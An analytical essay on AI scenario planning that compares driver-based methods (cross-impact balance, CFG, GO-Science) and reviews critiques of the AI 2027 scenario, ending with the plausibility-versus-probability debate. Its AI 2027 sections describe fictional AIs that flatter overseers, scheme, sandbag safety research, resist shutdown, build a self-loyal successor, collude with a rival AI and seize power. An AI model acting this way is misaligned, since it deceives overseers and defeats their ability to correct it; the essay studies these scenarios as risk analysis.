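| If this is the case | Push towards fast progress | Push towards rivalry | Push towards strict rules |
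|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | | −1 | −1 |
| Rivalry | +2 | | −2 |
| Cooperation | −1 | | +2 |
| Strict rules | −1 | −1 | |
| Loose rules | +1 | 0 | |

Rivalry, for instance, speeds up progress because governments fund it, and weakens rules because no government wants to slow its own companies. Fast progress makes strict rules a little more likely because it alarms people. Adding up these effects for all eight combinations gives the following.

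| Combination | Total push towards fast progress | Total push towards rivalry | Total push towards strict rules | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, rivalry, loose | +3 | +2 | −1 | Yes |
| Fast, rivalry, strict | +1 | +1 | −1 | No: rules would loosen |
| Fast, cooperation, strict | −2 | +1 | +3 | No: progress would slow and rivalry return |
| Fast, cooperation, loose | 0 | +2 | +3 | No: rivalry would return and rules tighten |
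| Slow, rivalry, loose | +3 | −1 | −3 | No: progress would speed up and rivalry ease |
| Slow, rivalry, strict | +1 | −2 | −3 | No: all three would change |
| Slow, cooperation, strict | −2 | −2 | +1 | Yes |
| Slow, cooperation, loose | 0 | −1 | +1 | No: rules would tighten |

Only two of the eight worlds are internally consistent. In the second row, rivalry pushes the rules towards loose (−2) more strongly than fast progress pushes them towards strict (+1), so the strict rules would not last. A pairwise check would probably not have ruled out this world, because strict rules can exist alongside either rivalry or fast progress.

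The result depends on the numbers. If rivalry weakened rules by 1 instead of 2, the pushes on the rules in the second row would cancel out, and fast progress with rivalry and strict rules would become a third consistent world. An analyst can at least see which judgment is responsible and ask others about it. The basic method also adds pushes together, so it works poorly when one factor changes the effect of another.

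### What it found in climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of emissions scenarios that researchers used for years. The four main storylines came from what is in effect a 2×2 matrix, with economic versus environmental priorities on one axis and a globalising versus a more regional world on the other.

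Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied cross-impact balance analysis to these scenarios in a 2012 paper in *Environmental Research Letters*. They scored the storylines for internal consistency, and built and ranked a very large number of other combinations of the same elements. The four storylines varied widely in consistency. They also found that the published set underrepresented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon.

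Schweizer and Kriegler's finding is good evidence that experts who write storylines by discussion can overlook a coherent future, even when they have all its elements in front of them. The omission was awkward because people use emissions scenarios partly to prepare for high emissions. However, the analysis could only rearrange elements that the scenario writers had already thought of, not add new ones.

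The three-driver example shows how much that can matter. Suppose somebody adds a fourth driver, whether a serious AI accident occurs. Fast progress, rivalry and loose rules each push towards an accident by 1, and their opposites each push against it by 1. An accident pushes towards strict rules by 2 and has no other effect. The absence of an accident has no effect.

Adding accidents as a fourth driver gives sixteen combinations, of which two are consistent. One is slow progress with cooperation, strict rules and no accident, which was also consistent before. The other is fast progress with rivalry, strict rules and an accident. Fast progress with rivalry and loose rules is no longer consistent, because those three features make an accident more likely, and an accident would lead to tighter rules. The three-driver analysis had ruled out fast progress with rivalry and strict rules as incoherent,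 although its arithmetic was correct. Systematic methods can thoroughly test combinations of drivers, but people still choose which drivers to include.

### What AI scenario writers vary

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without starting from a list of drivers. Several other groups did start from a list, and they published enough for a comparison.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings. Its two headline variables, the speed of AI progress and the centralisation of development, would give only four scenarios, but it also uses other drivers. The team removed combinations of drivers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten broad stories, and revised them with outside experts.

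CFG dropped 16 factors but names only 13, and it doesn't explain the other three. Of the 13, it dropped three as consequences of other factors and ten as causes that act through other factors. The ten include public backlash, a global economic crisis, poor security at AI companies, a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off chip supplies, and a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month.

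Dropping a cause is safe if all its effects pass through one driver that stays on the list. By CFG's own account, Taiwan fails that condition, because a disruption there could at once limit computing power, start an economic crisis and make an arms race more likely. Theft is similar, since it could both put powerful models in public hands and shorten the American lead. A scenario team that varies the affected drivers separately will tend to treat simultaneous changes in them as a coincidence, even though one event could cause them all within a week. CFG seems to have recognized this problem, as an invasion of Taiwan reappears in one of its endings, Hot War. The limit on high-quality training data, another of the ten, reappears as a baseline assumption of the scenario in which progress levels off.

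CFG's first draft assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Outside experts suggested that the powers might instead settle into a long standoff, and the published version includes both endings.

GO-Science used a similar process with fewer drivers. In 2023 it had five, each with two extremes, which made 32 combinations. Checks for coherence cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 set has six drivers, each on a five-point scale, which allows 15,625 (5^6) profiles. The report again describes five. GO-Science added one of them, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

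GO-Science acknowledges that its drivers may be missing some influences. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, but says that laws, culture or restricted access could prevent this. It also says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led governments to intervene. However, the scenarios include trust only as part of the adoption driver, and they exclude intervention by the British government so that other departments can test their own policies against them. This exclusion is reasonable for a stress test, but it means the five scenarios do not represent a range of likely outcomes for Britain.

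RAND (2025) took a narrower approach, with eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the fortunes of nations that vary how centralised AGI development is. Its newsletter summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), names a decentralised world ("Cold War 2"), a centralised one ("The New '90s") and one in which development halts ("The Corked Bottle"). In a review rather than a set of scenarios, Sarma and colleagues identify three key questions behind experts' disagreements: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly capabilities will grow in a takeoff.

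| Factor | CFG | GO-Science | Also prominent in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability | Two drivers: useful agents and automated AI research | Capability | Sarma and colleagues' review |
| Concentration of development | One driver: a clear front-runner | Distribution and model access | RAND's eight scenarios |
| Relations between states | Three drivers: the US lead over China, a government-backed race and a safety agreement | Global cooperation | |
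| Human control of AI | One driver: alignment methods that keep working as AI outgrows human feedback | Security | |
| Misuse by people | One driver: guardrails | Security, in the same driver as control | |
| Public access to model weights | One driver | Part of distribution and model access | |
| Spread through the economy | Set aside as a consequence | Adoption | Sarma and colleagues' review |
| Job losses | Set aside as a consequence | Labour displacement | |
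| Public backlash | Set aside as a cause | Trust, as part of adoption | |
| Supply of AI chips from Taiwan | Set aside as a cause | Supply chains in general, as part of global cooperation | |
| Theft of models and secrets | Set aside as a cause | Not a driver | |
| Belief that AI is conscious | Set aside as a cause | Not a driver | |

Capability and concentration are the most common drivers. CFG and GO-Science both include control, misuse, access to weights and relations between states, but divide them differently. CFG can describe a world in which AI does what its developers want and criminals use it to cause a catastrophe. GO-Science combines control and misuse in a single security score, so a score in the middle could reflect either problem. Only GO-Science has a separate driver for labour displacement, which is unsurprising because every British department is supposed to use the document.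 Theft and belief in AI consciousness appear only among the drivers CFG rejected.

The recurring drivers would be better evidence of what matters if the groups had worked separately. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of CFG's scenarios, describes a method that relied on consulting experts, many of them from the same small field. Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*, gave the CFG team early ideas about which factors to track. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, then gave feedback on CFG's drafts, as did Jeff Alstott of RAND. Kokotajlo also commented on the review by Sarma and colleagues. CFG left out people employed by AI companies, to stay independent of commercial interests, and looked for specialists in Chinese policy and biological weapons. But a factor that Kokotajlo's circle tends to overlook could easily be missing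 from several of these sets.

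## What critics say AI 2027 leaves out

Critics have gone through *AI 2027* almost month by month, so it is a good place to look for any factor that Kokotajlo's circle might tend to overlook. They say it neglects defensive technology, rival companies, distrust between AIs and the slowness of institutions. Much of this is in the text or its notes, but with values the critics dispute.

### From data centres to a committee vote

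*AI 2027* begins with computing power. OpenBrain trains its public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 arithmetic operations, and is building data centres that could handle ten times as many. It concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, to outrun China and its American competitors. The AI Futures Project uses a multiplier to track how much these AIs speed up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

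| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind by mid-2026 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Adapting Agent-2 for its own research |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Still two months behind |

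In August 2027, DeepCent, the Chinese rival, has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has a fifth. The stolen model and a steady leak of secrets keep DeepCent close behind.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs become less trustworthy. The company mostly trains them to succeed at hard tasks and can check their honesty only in narrow areas, so the training rewards them for seeming honest. Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear. Agent-4 has its own goals and schemes to keep them. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to the model, which suggests it had been underperforming on purpose, but the evidence is circumstantial.

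In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks their memo, and the US government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that a pause would hand the lead to China.

In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and makes a deal with the Chinese AI, and the two arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

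In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, catches them telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then builds weaker AIs whose reasoning people can read, and works back up to a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

### What the authors vary and what they fix

*AI 2027* mainly varies the committee's vote, which would be reversed if two members changed sides. The slowdown ending also needs good luck after the vote, because OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028. Max Harms writes in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that this ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the piece, but Harms wrote it in a personal capacity.

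AI 2027 holds other factors fixed and states several of them. One is that Agent-3 and Agent-4 do much of their thinking in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. The AI Futures Project concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". The project therefore treats the readability of an AI's reasoning as a decisive variable, so critics can't fairly call it omitted.

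AI 2027 also assumes that somebody notices Agent-4's scheming, though it says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would. Without that discovery there would be no memo and probably no vote, so the slowdown ending could not begin.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained its level of detail in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A vague story is more likely to be true, but he and his co-authors thought it worth working out specific hypotheses in detail, even if any one of them is unlikely. A critic can still ask whether the ending depends on a particular detail.

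### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks whether superintelligence could really kill everyone, setting aside whether it will arrive as soon as AI 2027 describes. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

Buterin criticises AI 2027 for giving the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's abilities roughly where they were. Yet the scenario's own chart of technologies includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters.

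He then estimates what such measures could do against an airborne disease. Better air quality might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop the spread of measles, which each infected person passes to roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Equipment that constantly sequences the genetic material in the air would also make it hard for an engineered virus to infect the whole world unnoticed.

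Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, though he doesn't promise people a clean victory if it did. He names three conditions: local authorities must control physical security and not all depend on Consensus-1, the AI must be unable to switch off their defences by hacking, and it must not have persuaded everyone that defences are unnecessary.

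He is optimistic about defending against hacking, because software developers could use the same superhuman bug-finders as attackers and fix the bugs before releasing the code. To resist AI persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that works for them and is only slightly weaker than the persuader. If not everyone can get one in time, he thinks at least politicians, officials and programmers should.

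AI 2027 does include some defence. In the race ending, both governments build missile interceptors and drones that hunt other drones. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese hackers reach a deadlock, and a footnote cites a theoretical paper as predicting that defence will eventually have the advantage in cyberwarfare. But the race ending includes no biological defence. Drones kill the few people in bunkers and submarines who survive the viruses.

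Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence at a rival company could foil any particular method of attack, but he objects that no such rival would exist. As far as he remembers, the scenario doesn't address this "one way or another", but he imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028. So AI 2027 does leave out whether anyone outside OpenBrain and DeepCent still has a powerful AI.

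Buterin's filters and sensors alone would probably not save the humans in the race ending. AI 2027 puts the last real chance of keeping control in December 2027, two and a half years before Consensus-1 releases the viruses. By 2030, filters might keep people alive under AI rule, but Kokotajlo expects Consensus-1 to win a conventional war too, since it commands the robot armies of the world's two largest economies. He concedes that events would be messier than the story, which the team kept short and simple. In the story, Consensus-1 waits to attack until it is nearly certain of success, so better defences might only delay the attack.

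Defence against persuasion could matter much sooner, when officials are deciding whether to trust Agent-4 and Agent-5. Commenters on the repost argued about whether OpenBrain could build such defences itself. Researcher Tom Davidson suggested that employees ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare its list with one by human experts. An obvious gap in the AI's list would look suspicious, and the company could train the AI not to leave things out.

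Kokotajlo compared this to OpenAI's governance. He said experts could list ten reforms that would prevent the company from gathering unaccountable power, and OpenAI is probably pursuing none of them, but few people treat that as proof of bad intent. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that an entire company pressing its AI would be more like the government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI, which would have an effect. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but in his story only a few junior employees do.

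Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of three to five pages. It would describe the defensive technology people could start on now, the point where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by 2035 or so. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the defences, and when, without OpenBrain's AI undermining them. Shanzson took up the challenge with a "Vitalik-inspired" version in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, agreeing with Buterin that events would take longer and that people might be underestimating what humans can do.

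### One OpenBrain or several companies

Kokotajlo says he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly improve AI. Harms expects several companies to stay that close.

Harms objects to AI 2027 "lumping everything" into OpenBrain. When Harms wrote, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were noticeably different but close in ability. Researchers share ideas when they change jobs or talk at parties, and companies publish results or spy on one another. OpenAI once had a clear lead and lost it. Harms therefore predicts that competitors will be less than two months behind the leader in January 2027, and that by August there will be several "countries" of AI geniuses in data centres instead of one. Harms is much more comfortable with a single Chinese effort, because China's government seems keener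 on centralising.

AI 2027 does include American competitors to OpenBrain and puts them 3–9 months behind. The AI Futures Project explains that it invented a leader to avoid singling out a real company. In July 2027 the competitors release AIs that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. The scenario also includes the leaks Harms describes, since OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. The government then requires security clearances and taps employees' phones. The size of the lead is therefore a stated assumption, and Harms assumes a different lead.

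The AI Futures Project replied to Harms in a post on reactions to AI 2027, saying that most industries have a technological leader and that a very fast intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a large gap in ability. With a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a one-month lead would equal more than four years of ordinary research.

Gatlen, in a response on LessWrong, finds it inconsistent that small leads become enormous in AI 2027, yet DeepCent stays close while Anthropic and Google DeepMind drop out of the picture. The theft of Agent-2 and the distribution of computing power partly explain this. In the slowdown ending, the government takes most of the computing power of the five trailing American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The five therefore contribute an average of about 6%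 of the world total each, compared with DeepCent's 10%. But the largest of them could easily have matched DeepCent, and it might also have hired OpenBrain's researchers or stolen its secrets.

In the slowdown ending, after the October vote, the President uses a wartime production law to shut down these companies' most advanced AI projects and brings their leaders into OpenBrain. The race ending never mentions the companies again after the vote. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the authors "don't really talk about it" there, and imagines a merger.

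The slowdown ending depends heavily on the takeover of the trailing American companies. OpenBrain gives up its lead to rebuild its AI safely, then regains it because it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. With its original 20% share of the world's AI computing power, it would have had only twice as much. If American competitors were less than two months behind, as Harms expects, they would have been free to overtake OpenBrain while it was repairing its AI, and a committee that oversees only OpenBrain couldn't have voted to stop them.

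Gatlen doubts that the government would force a merger on companies as politically powerful as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. AI 2027 discloses in a footnote that the takeover is possible only because the companies' leaders cooperate, bringing no lawsuits and accepting token payments. The scenario holds this condition fixed, and changing it would probably change the slowdown ending.

The effect of more competitors on the race ending is less clear. Competition would make it harder for anyone to slow down, but it might also leave an independent company able to build Buterin's defences or expose Agent-5. Davidson takes this as a reason not to concentrate AI development in one project. He argues that a company six months behind could still be useful, because an AI takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years. Kokotajlo doubts that any of the competitors would have a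 trustworthy AI, because he expects the extra work of making one safe to delay a company by more than three months. Settling this would require an estimate of how long that work takes, and the story offers only one invented example.

### Distrust between AIs

The race ending also requires AIs to cooperate with one another. Agent-4 has to create a successor it can trust with its future, and Agent-5 has to make a deal with a Chinese AI that has different goals.

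Gatlen doubts both steps. Agent-4 would need to ensure that a more capable AI shares its goals, the same problem its human makers failed to solve. Gatlen gives it a 7.4% chance of solving this well enough within the month the story allows, and a 21.3% chance of believing that it has. If it didn't believe so, it would have good reason to stall, and Gatlen puts the chance of a delay of at least three months in that case at 58.2%. These figures are intuitive guesses and are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

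AI 2027 does consider how hard it would be for Agent-4 to align its successor. In September 2027, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to its replacement. The race ending describes Agent-4's difficulty at some length, including its uncertainty about which of its own goals are its real ones. Agent-4 puts off most of these questions by giving Agent-5 the single goal of protecting Agent-4. It also has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, so each copy does about five years of work in a month, whereas about ten human specialists have access to the project. Gatlen disagrees with AI 2027 about how difficult the problem is.

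A three-month delay would matter in the story because DeepCent is two months behind and could catch up. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, so the race might end just as badly. The delay would help people only if they used it to uncover the scheming.

The bargain with the Chinese AI has further problems. DeepCent's AI is much weaker than Agent-5 and couldn't easily check whether their joint successor was a trick. The two would also have to combine their values in one system, perhaps before their human overseers became suspicious. Gatlen proposes a simpler contract. If a fight would destroy both AIs in 50% of cases, with Agent-5 winning in 40% and DeepCent's AI in 10%, they could instead hold a lottery that Agent-5 has an 80% chance of winning and DeepCent's AI a 20% chance. Each would double its chance of survival, but nobody could enforce the result.

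AI 2027 does address enforcement. In the slowdown ending, where the American AI is aligned, the two AIs openly distrust each other and design chips that can run only their treaty-abiding successor. Once most chips on both sides have been replaced, cheating would require winning a civil war first. The race ending relies on a similar replacement of chips, but Gatlen's worry about verification is strongest there because the gap in ability is larger. DeepCent's AI is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses by the middle of that year.

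Commenters on Buterin's essay suggested that a misaligned AI might make a deal with humans instead of with another AI, which neither ending of AI 2027 explores. Davidson pointed out that if one AI informed on the others, their plot could collapse, and that humans can back their promises with legal institutions. An AI breaking the law to seize power has less to back its promises with.

Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that humans would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if the offer would work. People might also be unable to tell which AI was lying. Another commenter argued that humans could never verify that a superintelligence was keeping its side of the deal. Kokotajlo again asked for a written alternative, this time five pages long.

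AI 2027 comes closest to depicting a deal between AIs and humans in an American intelligence briefing about a rogue AI seeking protection from a foreign power. The scenario therefore does leave out such deals, but the omission is decisive only if people could make a credible offer before the AIs had secured their position.

The slowdown ending raises the opposite question of why Agent-4 doesn't resist. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why an AI that runs the company's cybersecurity would let the committee cut the link between its copies. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo calls this a good objection that he had considered before publication. He suggests that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He adds that readers who think Agent-4 would talk its way out can treat this as an objection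 to the slowdown ending, because the race ending already shows an AI doing so.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and from the much slower changes that organisations must make to use those products well. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In dangerous activities such as driving, developers must also gather evidence of safety at each step before taking the next. Slow adoption can therefore hold back AI's capabilities as well as its economic effects.

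Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, describes several ways success slows AI companies down. They turn from startups into service providers for large corporations, the public turns against them, and the more computing power their customers use, the less remains for research.

*AI 2027* includes slow institutions. In late 2026 bureaucracy delays the US Defense Department's use of OpenBrain's AIs, and in 2028 new medicines still pass through the drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed. But these delays cannot hold up research in the scenario, because the most important work happens inside OpenBrain before the outside world has adopted much AI. Replying to Leicht, the AI Futures Project agrees that the effects he describes are real but says that most development in its scenario takes place out of public view.

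Leicht had anticipated this reply, and argued that investors and governments will keep increasing their support only if they see AI succeeding in the wider economy. The scenario's own figures give him some support, since OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on computing, and so depends on outside money. The authors answer that the intelligence explosion takes only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors happy for that long. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion though it had never made a product.

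That answer covers the year of the explosion but not the years of investment before it. If disappointing sales cut spending on data centres in 2026, the explosion would start later or run more slowly. AI 2027 includes the factor Leicht raises, but he disagrees with the scenario about how strong it is.

Adoption matters again after October 2027, when Narayanan and Kapoor's argument bears more directly on the ending. In the race ending, the committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy within weeks, senior officials come to rely on its advice, and the armed forces put aside their discomfort about removing humans from decisions. Governments create special economic zones without the usual regulations, and the robot factories there soon produce a million robots a month. If ministries, generals and regulators took years to hand over authority, Agent-5 would lack the political influence and machines it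 needs, and people would have longer to discover its aims. AI 2027 counters that the race makes officials hurry, because they believe China is only a few months behind.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than computers in nearly every way, so he suggests ten years as a naive middle estimate. He adds that adoption might be faster still, because companies adopting computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialised software, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself. In *AI 2027*, most of this adoption takes one or two years.

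Later in 2025, people from both sides wrote a joint article on their common ground. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong artificial general intelligence, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of the dispute about adoption is therefore about when AI will be able to manage its own adoption, and how cautious institutions will be when it can. Adding another driver to the scenario would not settle either question.

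### Bottlenecks, dates and shocks

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, thinks AI 2027 underestimates bottlenecks in research. AI 2027 estimates that AI's help would cut the time needed to reach full superintelligence from about a hundred years to roughly one. Newman invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If 1% of the work still moves at human speed, the job can't go more than 100 times faster, however fast the rest gets.

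AI 2027 also includes bottlenecks, so Newman's objection is about how strong they are. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its research goes only four times faster. In its reply to Newman, the AI Futures Project endorses a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that once AIs surpass the best humans at every research task, no task remains that only people can do, so a critic has to show that a shortage of computing power for experiments would be the limit.

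Some of the harshest critics have attacked the arithmetic behind the dates. The blogger titotal and Peter Johnson, a commenter on LessWrong, both criticised the model published alongside AI 2027. One version assumes that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the starting point would hardly matter. Johnson joked that "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The AI 2027 team admitted that they had implemented this trend in a "quick-and-dirty way", though they still thought it a real possibility. They moved their median back by a year and a half in July 2025 and published a new model that December. Correcting the calculation changes the date but doesn't add a factor to the story.

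Critics also say AI 2027 leaves out disruptions such as wars, crashes and scandals. Harms finds the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and compares it to a building plan that allows no time for anything to go wrong. Surprises can speed AI up, but Harms expects them to slow it down more. In the response scenario *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, which Yitzi posted on LessWrong, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests restrict the growth of computing power and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

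The AI Futures Project answered that this could happen. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance, none is likely enough to appear in a story that always takes the most probable next step. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. The project gives this as one reason why its median date is later than its most likely year.

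A delay could also change how the story ends. Kokotajlo accepts that a longer timeline leaves more room to build defensive technology, and Harms recalls him saying he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030. A war over Taiwan could do more than cause a delay. In the story, the island makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and Chinese officials repeatedly discuss a blockade or an invasion. AI 2027 includes the risk of war but assumes that peace holds.

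## Plausibility, probability and the effect of detail

The AI Futures Project defended leaving wars and crashes out of *AI 2027* by arguing that no single shock was likely enough to include. Planners in Shell's tradition would not have estimated those probabilities, since they ask whether a future could happen and refuse to say how likely it is. Their critics answer that readers will then guess the likelihood themselves, and that a detailed story makes them guess too high.

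### Why planners refuse to give odds

Shell's planners deliberately left probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s. Michael Jefferson, later the company's chief economist, explained that numbers drew too much attention and that participants lost interest in any future with a low probability, even if it could do great damage. Derbyshire reports this explanation in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* and adds a more theoretical one from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who wrote to Jefferson in the 1980s that scenario planning and his ideas had an "essential unity".

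Shackle thought that probability suited only events that repeat, such as coin tosses, where anyone can count how often each outcome occurs. Shell could not close refineries over and over to see how often that worked, and closing them once would change the situation in which it made its next choice. Shackle called such a choice a crucial decision.

Many economists reply that a probability can express how confident someone is, as when a person bets on an election that will happen only once. Shackle had a second objection, which applies to these personal probabilities too. The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 100%. Suppose a planner gives three futures 50%, 30% and 20%, then thinks of a fourth and gives it 20%. The first three must then fall to 40%, 24% and 16%, although the planner has learned nothing against any of them.

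Shackle proposed asking instead how surprised one would be if an outcome happened. The scale runs from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to astonishment. Several outcomes can score zero, and adding another does not change the existing scores. For each course of action, the decision-maker picks the gain and the loss that most attract attention, given how large and how surprising they are, and then compares the courses of action by these pairs. As Derbyshire notes, intuitive logics also directs planners to extreme but plausible outcomes with a large impact.

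The objection that probabilities must add up to one is weaker than it looks. If only one of the futures can happen, discovering another possibility should make the others less likely. A careful forecaster would also have reserved some probability for "something else". Shackle dismissed this remainder as an admission that the list was incomplete. It is, but it also requires the forecaster to estimate how incomplete the list is, which people do badly.

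Scenario planners have had trouble defining plausibility. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) defines a sufficiently plausible scenario as one with enough evidence to be considered "occurrable", and tests the idea on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Under this definition, evidence determines whether a scenario is included, but the included scenarios are not ranked by plausibility. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

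People may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable" when asked to imagine outcomes. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants in a simulated exercise chose values to represent extreme outcomes. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, but the word "surprising" did change the answers. A facilitator who asks for plausible futures may therefore get much the same list as one who asks for probable futures.

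Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the long argument over the terms "plausibility" and "probability" to cultural clashes between people who prefer numbers and those who prefer stories, people who hope to approximate prediction and those who think it impossible, and people who see scenario planning as a science and those who see it as an art. They present their conclusions as tentative and hope to dissolve some of these divisions. The same disagreement had practical consequences in climate policy, where governments had to decide how much to spend.

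### The climate dispute

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". It contains 40 scenarios, produced with six computer models, and its writers argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. In 2001 the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, without estimating which part of that range was more likely.

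The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must assess how likely warming is before they can decide how to combat it. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), he expected that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely.

Treating scenarios as equally likely lets whoever compiled the set unintentionally influence the probabilities that readers assign. Suppose a city planning a sea wall has four scenarios, three with 2°C of warming and one with 4°C. An engineer who weights them equally will put the chance of 4°C at 25%. If the scenario writers had included a second 4°C scenario, the engineer would have put that chance at 40%, though nothing about the climate had changed.

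Two months after Schneider's article, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two contributors to the emissions scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They urged scientists to research all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. The IPCC's lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a forecast a century ahead was accepted widely enough to survive review. They could use measurements to estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but had no comparable way to estimate the chance that, say, the world economy would turn away from coal in the 2060s.

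Others tried anyway, and one team put the 90% range for warming at 1.1–4.5°C, while another put it at 1.7–4.9°C. The ranges are close enough to be useful to an engineer, and both imply that the IPCC's highest figure was unlikely. Neither range proves that the social assumptions behind it were right.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) proposed using probability later in policy analysis. Analysts usually estimate how likely each future is and then choose the best policy. Lempert and colleagues think this fails when experts cannot agree on how the system works or what to value, because decision-makers will believe whichever probabilities suit their politics. They suggest that analysts start with a policy, run it through thousands of possible futures to find those in which it does badly, and only then ask how likely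 those futures would have to be to justify another policy.

The same approach would work for a risk that a takeoff narrative leaves out. Suppose $1 billion of extra security at an AI company would prevent a theft that would cost the public $20 billion. The security is worth buying if the chance of theft is above 5%. An official who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 60% can agree on the purchase without settling their dispute. Lempert and colleagues admit that the method still depends on judgment, since analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies to compare.

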